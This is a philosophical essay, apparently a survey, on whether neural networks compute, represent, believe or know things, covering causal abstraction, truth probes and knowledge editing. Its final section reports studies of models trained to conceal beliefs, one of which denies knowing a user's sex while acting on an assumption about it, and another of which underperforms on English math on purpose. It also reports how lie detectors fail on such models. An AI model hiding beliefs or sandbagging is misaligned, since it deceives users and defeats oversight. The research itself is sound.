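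Accuracy is harder to remove. Suppose people's estimates of width are always a tenth too large. The estimates still correlate with width just as closely, so we notice the error only when people open their fingers too wide to pick up a block. Egan will say that this is error relative to a task, and Rescorla will say that this is what he meant by accuracy.

### Finding the vehicles

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles but not about content. Neuroscientists identify vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with something they are interested in, such as an edge or the start of a signal, and provisionally treating the activity as representing it. They then revise their ideas about the vehicle and its content together. They may decide, for example, that the vehicle is the timing of the signals rather than their rate,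 or a population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies argue that if researchers use content to identify vehicles, content can't be optional. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either full realism or pragmatism about both vehicles and content.

Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that an edge is a thing in the world, not a content. Researchers can vary the edge while they measure the brain's response, and the theory includes the causal link between the edge and the response. A provisional content may help them find a vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the vehicle has that content essentially.

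The history of the Othello network supports both sides. Researchers found the simple pattern for each square only when they looked for "mine" and "yours", so the choice of content guided the search, as Mace and Roskies say. But once they had found the pattern, they could write it down as a list of numbers and test its effects without mentioning discs. Egan can fairly distinguish how we find something from what it is. However, a layer with hundreds of units contains endless patterns that could be written down this way, so she needs some fact, other than our interests, that makes a few of them the vehicles of a computation.

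### One gate, two functions

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir argues that the facts about a mechanism do not even determine which function it computes. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high if either of its inputs is high. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes AND if low voltage stands for "true", because its output is low only when both inputs are low.

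A similar problem affects the grouping of voltages into values. Suppose another gate has three voltage levels and gives a high output for two high inputs, a low output for two low inputs, and a medium output for any other pair of inputs.

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | High and medium count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
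| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR, and no further measurement of the gate would favour either.

Shagrir connects the two-level gate to an artificial arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. In one arrangement, the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure, and we explain this by saying the gate computes OR. In the other, pressure produces low voltages, the arm moves only if both sensors detect it, and we say the gate computes AND. Shagrir thinks the function computed depends on what the voltages represent. If so, and if content is only a gloss, which function the gate computes is partly a gloss too.

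In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference lies in ordinary causal facts. Pressure causes high voltages in one arrangement and low voltages in the other. Once we have said how the gate responds to each voltage, there is nothing left to explain about it, and we don't need to ask what anything represents.

She seems right that the wiring distinguishes the two cases and that wiring is not content. But if the wiring to the sensors determines whether a mechanism computes AND or OR, that conflicts with her 2014 view that a mechanism computes the same function wherever it is placed, so that a filter in the eye would compute the same thing in the ear. She could reply that the function that stays the same is the full table of voltages, and that "AND" and "OR" are two ways of simplifying it. The names of the familiar functions would then be part of the gloss, as Shagrir warned,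 although the causes they summarise would still be real.

The network that compares pairs has the same ambiguity. An output of 0 means yes only because we decided to read it that way. If we connected the output to a button marked "different", the network would be computing whether the items differ instead of whether they match. This ambiguity matters little, because anyone who knows one reading can get the other by negating it. It would matter much more if the same network could count as running unrelated algorithms.

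### Does a rock run every program?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost anything can count as running almost any program. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four states in four seconds, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, and a simple machine alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. Putnam proved in 1988 that one can do this for any ordinary physical system and any machine with a finite number of states and no input or output. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Searle's broader thesis that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description.

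If they are right, saying that a brain or a network computes a certain function tells us nothing about it. Some writers accept this. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) adopts the term "abstraction fallacy" for the mistake of treating a computational description as a physical process in its own right. Michael Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, denies that brains really carry out the computations that neuroscientists attribute to them, and Egan asks whether his argument also covers artificial systems. It is hard to see how it could at the lowest level, since engineers built neural networks to multiply and add. But nobody built the Othello network to keep track of a board, so the argument might still apply to any algorithm that we think a network has learned.

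Most philosophers reply that a machine runs a program only if it goes through the right states and *would* have behaved differently if its state or input had been different. David Chalmers added that the parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the physical system. The rock meets neither condition. The definitions of A and B cover only what happened, not what the rock would have done if somebody had cooled it after two seconds.

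### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this reply into a test that researchers can run on a network. They start with an algorithm whose steps compute certain variables, and match each variable with something in the network. Then they make a change in the network and the matching change in the algorithm, let both run, and compare the results. The network implements the algorithm if, for every such change,

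translate(run(network, change)) = run(algorithm, matching change)

The network that compares pairs passes. For the input (0, 1, 0, 1), the answer is yes because both pairs differ. If we replace the values of h₁ and h₂ with 0 and 0, the values they have when the first two items are the same, the output becomes |0 − 1| = 1, or no. The algorithm also answers no if we change its variable "the first pair is the same" from false to true.

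The test can also rule out an algorithm that fits the network's behaviour. If items are coded as 0 and 1, an algorithm that compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth, and then compares the results, gives the same answers. But the hidden units don't carry the information it needs. They are all 0 for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), although the first and third items match only in (0, 0, 0, 0). So the network compares neighbours, and this is true regardless of which description we find useful.

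*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that in one network that had learned the task, no grouping of hidden units matched the variables of the comparing algorithm. The researchers found the algorithm when they rotated the space of activations, so that they looked along new directions instead of at single units. Distributed representations require some step of this kind. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between network and algorithm shows where a variable is only if each variable has its own part of the network, or of the rotated space.

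### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers who allow rotations of the space must also decide which other transformations to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, with an unrestricted mapping, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm that solves it. The earlier warning about complicated translations rests on this result. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that in every layer each possible answer has some activation pattern that can produce it, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit. Large networks come close to meeting these assumptions.

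The proof uses the fact that if a layer loses no information, each input produces its own pattern of activation there. A mapping can then include a list that pairs each pattern with the value the algorithm's variable would have. When somebody changes that value, the mapping has to turn the result back into a pattern of activation, which can be any pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The match therefore comes entirely from the mapping, as it did for Putnam's rock, and requiring the system to respond correctly to changes no longer rules out trivial matches. The hand-built network avoids this problem only because its hidden units discard information.

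Sutter and colleagues also found that computers can learn such mappings. They scored a mapping by the share of changes after which the network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. On the comparison of pairs, a flexible mapping scored over 80 per cent for a small network with random weights. They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences like the earlier one about John giving a drink to Mary, in which a model has to supply the right name. The two smallest models never learned to do this. Yet the researchers found a perfect match with an algorithm for the task in untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random.

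### Limits that would restore the test

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest of those language models, simple mappings came close to a perfect match only after training, and their scores rose roughly as the model improved at the task. A flexible mapping scored almost the same at every stage of training. This suggests testing mappings on an untrained copy of the network, the same control used for probes.

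Simple mappings can be too strict, since some networks may store information in more complicated ways, but they can also be too lenient. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female and has no connections to anything later. The unit's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Elsewhere in the same layer is a direction that determines the verb, and the model outputs "is" when the value along it is negative and "are" when it is positive. With the unit's value written first, "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

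Now suppose that a researcher chooses the diagonal between these two directions and swaps the values along it. To move the sentence about the man towards the one about the woman, one takes the difference, (4, 0), and keeps only the part that lies along the diagonal, which is (2, 2). The result is

(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

and the model switches to "are". It looks as if the sex of the subject controlled the verb, although the unit that registers it does nothing. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found false features of this kind in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and of two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the imaginary case there is an easy check. Changing the extra unit by itself, from −2 to 2, leaves the verb as it was. In real models the two directions may be harder to separate.

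A better limit is to require that the mapping work in new cases. The flexible mappings in the 2025 study failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in their training, as one would expect if they had memorised a list. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes working in new cases the main requirement for a good explanation. If a child really compares pairs, we can predict that the child will cope with arrows after practising with faces. We can make similar predictions about a network, but only if the mapping follows the way the network itself handles new items. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which researchers located variables with linear mappings and used them to help predict when a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right.

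Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping. They treat the limits on mappings as standards for a good explanation, which depend on what we want to know. That would make the view of vehicles pragmatic, as well as the view of content, as Mace and Roskies predicted. But Egan can instead say that the real vehicles are the ones that continue to support correct predictions. We may decide for practical reasons that we care about new cases, but our decision doesn't determine whether a mapping works for new names.

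A realist about content can use the same argument. If the description "represents whether two faces have the same expression" fails when we give the network arrows to compare, but "represents whether two things are the same" still holds, then the second description is better by a standard that doesn't depend on our interests. Egan can reply that sameness is just the mathematical content, which she already counted as part of the theory. That is a good reply for a network that compares pairs. It is less clear what she would say about a state that we can use to predict a model's behaviour across thousands of new questions only if we describe it as being about the Eiffel Tower.

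## When a representation counts as belief or knowledge

Even if a realist is right that some state of a language model represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris, the model may not believe that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, and people's brains hold plenty of information without the people having that attitude towards it.

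In an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, men compared two almost identical photographs of the same person, one with the pupils enlarged. They regularly found the photograph with larger pupils more attractive, but they couldn't say why and generally noticed no difference. Some state in them had registered the size of the pupils and influenced their judgement, yet it seems wrong to say they believed that the pupils were larger. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such states subdoxastic: they help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Other examples would be stored rules of grammar, if speakers have them, and the visual system's measurements of the small differences between the two eyes' images, which it uses to compute depth.

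### Closed to awareness, cut off from inference

Stich thinks two features separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it when asked, whereas nobody can report the rules of their grammar by looking inward. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous": almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief. Suppose your language system has stored a rule r, and you come to believe that if r is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because you cannot use the stored rule in that inference. A linguist who also believes that r is a rule of English will draw the conclusion.

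Subdoxastic states may still take part in some inferences. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that the visual system infers how far away things are, and that the states it starts from must therefore be beliefs. Stich agrees that the visual system makes inferences but denies that only beliefs can take part in them. If he is right, a network can reason from Dallas to Texas to Austin without believing anything about Texas, because whether a state counts as a belief depends on how many other conclusions it could help the network reach.

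Gareth Evans wrote that a belief must "be at the service of many distinct projects". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. Depending on what else she wants and believes, she may refuse to eat it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies. She may even take a spoonful a day if she wants to become immune to cyanide and thinks small doses would help. By contrast, the state of a laboratory rat that has learned to avoid the soup is tied to that one response.

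The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks awareness matters more to belief than inference does. In a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he imagines someone who is disposed to judge consciously that r and believes that if r then Chomsky is mistaken, but never concludes that Chomsky is mistaken. We would call this person irrational, and Smithies takes this to show that they believe r, since nobody is irrational for failing to reason from a subdoxastic state. He then imagines someone who draws the conclusion without being disposed to judge that r. That also seems irrational, so he concludes that inference without conscious access is not enough for belief.

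If Smithies is right, nobody can show that a language model has beliefs without first showing that it is conscious. Stich's requirement that beliefs be reportable is easier to apply but not much more helpful, because companies train models in what to say about themselves. Inferential integration is the one mark of belief that researchers can test directly, and it comes in degrees. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that people's states, including the ones they put into words, meet such standards imperfectly, so a model should not fail for meeting them only as well as people do.

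### From "A is B" to "B is A"

A simple test is to teach a model a new fact and see whether it can use the fact in reverse. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington". The model then supplied the right name about 97 per cent of the time when given the description, but almost never supplied the right description when given the name. In similar tests, the right answer was no more probable than a random one. The researchers called this the reversal curse. When they asked GPT-4 about real celebrities, it could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

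If a layer works as a memory that maps keys to values, this may explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Weights that map the pattern for the film to the pattern for the director need not map the director back to the film. The model can then use the stored fact to answer some questions but not others, much as a subdoxastic state is available for only some inferences.

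The failure concerns facts stored in a model's weights. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that a Gemini model could reverse such statements almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, but could barely reverse them after being trained on them. Newer training methods reduce the problem, for example by including reversed copies of the text, but this supplies the missing direction instead of getting the model to infer it. The problem hasn't gone away by itself, since models in Detkov and Thomson's 2026 experiments that had learned who was whose parent still did not learn who was whose child.

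Combining two facts is closer to Stich's example about Chomsky. Mikita Balesni and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on two invented facts in separate documents could combine them if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. The models did better when one of the facts was real and they already knew it. So recently learned facts may be more isolated than other facts in the weights.

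Models can integrate more information than these failures suggest. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed place, "City 50337". Without writing out any reasoning, the model could identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country. No single training sentence contained that information, so the model must have combined many of them and connected the result with what it had already learned about Paris. This integration makes the model's state much less like the rat's.

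### Changing one fact and checking the others

If a person comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, their related beliefs should change too. Budding describes an edited model whose output placed the tower in Berlin and described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. A change in belief should have this kind of effect, but a single example could also come from a general shift towards Berlin-related words, like the shift that placed Obama's birthplace in Rome.

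Larger tests were discouraging. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and asked questions that depended on them. For example, someone who learns that Britain has a new prime minister should also change their answer about who is married to the prime minister. After editing with the method of Meng and colleagues, the model gave the new fact about 90 per cent of the time but correctly answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions that required further steps, compared with about 43 per cent of such questions before the edits. In the same year Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of 5,000 edits and found that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods they tried for changing the weights.

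The failure of an edit to spread may reflect the editing method, though, rather than how models hold facts they learned in the ordinary way. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on large numbers of made-up documents that treated a false claim as settled. They tested whether the models used the claim in related tasks, defended it under challenge and represented it internally as they did true claims. Direct editing did badly on these tests. The made-up documents often produced something that behaved like ordinary knowledge, unless the claim contradicted basic facts about the world. Models gave up those claims easily and represented them differently from true ones. One would expect roughly the same of a believer, who can accept a surprising report but not one that conflicts with nearly everything else they believe.

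### Four standards for belief

These tests examine what a model does with a fact. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look instead for an inner state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They propose four standards that such a state can meet to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy:* the state should mostly be right about things the model has had a good chance to learn. If it were usually wrong, it could not help to explain the model's success.
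- *Coherence:* it should respect logic and ignore wording. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity:* researchers should be able to read it in the same way for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- *Use:* the model should rely on it, as a believer would, in working out what to say.

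They suggest testing for use by asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state as a belief. This experiment applies Evans's idea, and it is more demanding than making the model say "false" when asked about umbrellas.

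Accuracy alone is too weak a standard because other properties coincide with truth on any usable list of sentences. Researchers can only include statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe would therefore pass the accuracy test, and it would also be coherent enough if most Westerners' beliefs are. For this reason Herrmann and Levinstein want all four standards together, though they admit that uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. They say that a model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Egan would probably see this as a gloss chosen for its usefulness.

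Like the features for Texas, such a mark is also momentary, so the standards fit judgement better than lasting belief.

### What the word "not" did to the probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried to fix the early truth probes, which had failed on negated statements. On scientific sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann added the same sentences without "not", and 550 negated sentences about companies, to the training data, but accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

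Later work suggests a neat explanation. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. Suppose that a layer contains two signals,

(gt, htp)

where g and h are their strengths. The first signal tracks truth. The second tracks whether the statement would be true *without* its "not", or in other words whether Paris and France go together. In statements without "not", p is always 1 and the two signals agree, so a probe trained only on those will use both. If it weights each signal by its strength, its score is

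g(gt) + h(htp) = t(g² + h²p)

For statements without "not", the probe's score is t(g² + h²), which always has the right sign. For negated statements, it is t(g² − h²). If h is larger than g, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If they are equal, every negated statement scores zero, so the score can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found all three situations in that one model. In layer 7, the signal that flips with "not" accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general signal for only about 10 per cent. Probes trained there on plain statements about cities got almost all the negated ones wrong. By layer 12 the two signals were about equally strong, and in the middle layers the general signal was stronger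 and the probes worked on negated statements too. The model seems to represent the link between Paris and France in earlier layers and to incorporate the "not" only in later ones.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, reported that larger models had a more abstract representation of truth, which held across topics and sentence structures. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, addressed probes' failures on negated statements by separating a general truth signal from one that reverses under negation. It reports 94 per cent accuracy in distinguishing true from false simple statements. For *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in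 Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On a copy of the 8B model with random weights, probes did little better than chance even on plain statements, so they were not creating the pattern themselves.

"Success" here meant only that a true statement was more likely than not to score higher than a false one. Bao and colleagues also used one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, near where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals balanced in the version trained to follow instructions. Some of the failures may therefore result from the choice of layer rather than from the model. Still, the trend with size is hard to dismiss, and it counts against the view that Levinstein and Herrmann's result revealed a permanent limit.

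Poulis and colleagues also used sums with several steps, and claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. The signal for truth appeared later in the network for these harder statements and carried over less well from simpler ones. Merely instructing the model to assess correctness changed the direction that separated true statements from false ones. So a probe that works on statements about capital cities is poor evidence about whether a model believes the conclusion of a long argument.

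### Strange wording, strange places and strange characters

Coherence also requires that rewording a statement not change the model's internal state, but *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that it often does. Superficial changes in how statements were presented made it harder for several kinds of probe to tell true statements from false ones inside several families of models. This happened even where the model usually answered correctly on standard tests.

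Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied how unfamiliar statements affect a model's other judgements. They put 100 statements in a prompt as if they were true, then asked about real facts. Some prompts used well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Across 21 models, the invented names generally made models stop accepting more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often over half.

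People would not stop believing that Surat is in India after hearing about Norminsk, an invented place. But a hundred statements about such places may also change how a model interprets the question, and "neither true nor false" was one of the available answers. Dies and colleagues also tested for instability inside the models by retraining a probe with the invented statements labelled as true. Retraining the probe leaves the model and its beliefs unchanged, so this test shows how cleanly the model's activations separate real facts from unfamiliar nonsense.

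When a model plays a character, it is harder to say whose beliefs a probe reads. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes did badly, especially at telling a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Bürger co-wrote the paper, so it was partly a test of his own earlier optimism. The probes may be bad, or a model playing a conspiracy theorist may have no settled view of its own for a probe to find. In the second case, any claim about what the model believes has to specify the prompt.

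### What knowledge adds

Knowledge requires truth, so nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. A true belief that is only a lucky guess is not knowledge either. On the traditional version of reliabilism, as Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman explain it, knowing something requires that it is true, that one believes it and that a reliable process produced the belief. A process that yields 100 beliefs, 80 of them true, is 80 per cent reliable.

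Paul Churchland accepted that knowledge requires reliability but did not want to define it in terms of belief or truth, which he thought applied only to sentence-like states. In a 2007 essay he proposed replacing truth with representational success. A street map succeeds if distances on it match distances in the city. A network's space of activations succeeds if the distances between its points match real similarities among the things they stand for. On this view, a network has knowledge if the process that produces its activations reliably places them well in such a space. A single pattern of activation cannot succeed by itself, because success depends on the distances between points.

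Guarini and colleagues tested this with networks that classified 89 photographs of faces as male or female. One network trained on 44 photographs and was tested on the other 45, and a second did the reverse. Each classified about 89 per cent of the new faces correctly, but they grouped the faces quite differently. It seems natural to call the two equally reliable without first checking whether either grouping matches real similarities among faces. It is also unclear what would count as a match, because one can measure distance in several ways and nothing about faces determines which is right. Churchland's idea works well for street maps, where a wrong distance makes you miss your exit. For faces, representational success at best helps explain why a network is reliable, but doesn't define reliability.

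A reliabilist who wants to credit networks with knowledge but not beliefs could more simply keep the truth requirement and replace "belief" with "inner state that represents something as being so". The Paris and Berlin network would then know where the Eiffel Tower is if it accurately represents the tower's location and its training reliably produces accurate representations. On this view, subdoxastic states can be knowledge too. Hess's subjects, or at least their visual systems, would know which pupils were larger, and vision scientists do talk that way. Smithies would reject this. He allows that conscious perception can justify beliefs, but he thinks an unconscious state can do so only if it is itself subject to standards of rationality, and subdoxastic states are not. Both sides can agree that the network has something valuable that a lucky guesser lacks, and much of the remaining disagreement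 is about whether to call it knowledge.

Reliability also depends on how we describe the process. Suppose a network answers 98 of 100 ordinary questions about the tower correctly, but only 60 of 100 unusually worded ones. The process behind its answer to an ordinary question is 98 per cent reliable if we count only ordinary questions, but 79 per cent reliable if we average over both kinds. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have not agreed on a solution. We can often ignore it with people, because someone who knows where the tower is can cope with most wordings. The results on brittle wording show that models can fail when the wording changes, so the description we choose can determine whether we say a model knows something.

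### Knowing something and not saying it

In 2025 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported that language models hold more knowledge than their outputs show. They scored answers in two ways, by the model's probability of giving them and by a probe trained on its activations. For each method, they measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same question. The probe did better by an average of 40 per cent in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

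This shows that when the model is given the right answer, its activations contain information that its usual way of answering doesn't use. That isn't enough to establish a hidden belief, because the experiment doesn't show the model using the information. Evans would say that a state serves no projects at all if it never helps the model reach the answer or anything that follows from it. In some of these cases, it would be fair to say that the model could recognise the answer, which is a weaker claim than that it knows the answer.

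To show that a model is lying, we must also show that it believes the opposite of what it tells us. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may now believe it is green, or may have learned to give the response without believing anything either way. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

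So they trained 13 models of their own and checked for the beliefs. One kind treats every user as female but denies having any idea of the user's sex. If the user asks for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", the model chooses the feminine "allée", and its written reasoning gives the user's sex as the reason. The same assumption turned up in tasks outside its training. This is the spread of uses that Evans asked for, so it is reasonable to say that the model believes the user is female, even while it denies knowing the user's sex.

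Lie detectors did poorly on these models. The researchers scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that relied on activations or on the probabilities of answers typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the specially trained models. A detector that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected for beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. They see no easy way to avoid this selection, because proving that a model has a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. They conclude that current detectors may help in an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

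Even the best of these cases shows belief rather than knowledge. The model would have assumed the user was female whoever was typing, so it is right only by luck. Another of the 13 models comes closer to knowledge. It does badly on mathematics questions in English but answers normally in any other language. If it reliably solves a problem in French, there is good reason to say it has the knowledge the problem requires. To show that it also knows the answer while getting the English version wrong, researchers would have to find the correct answer in its activations at that moment, change it, and see that change affect what the model does next.
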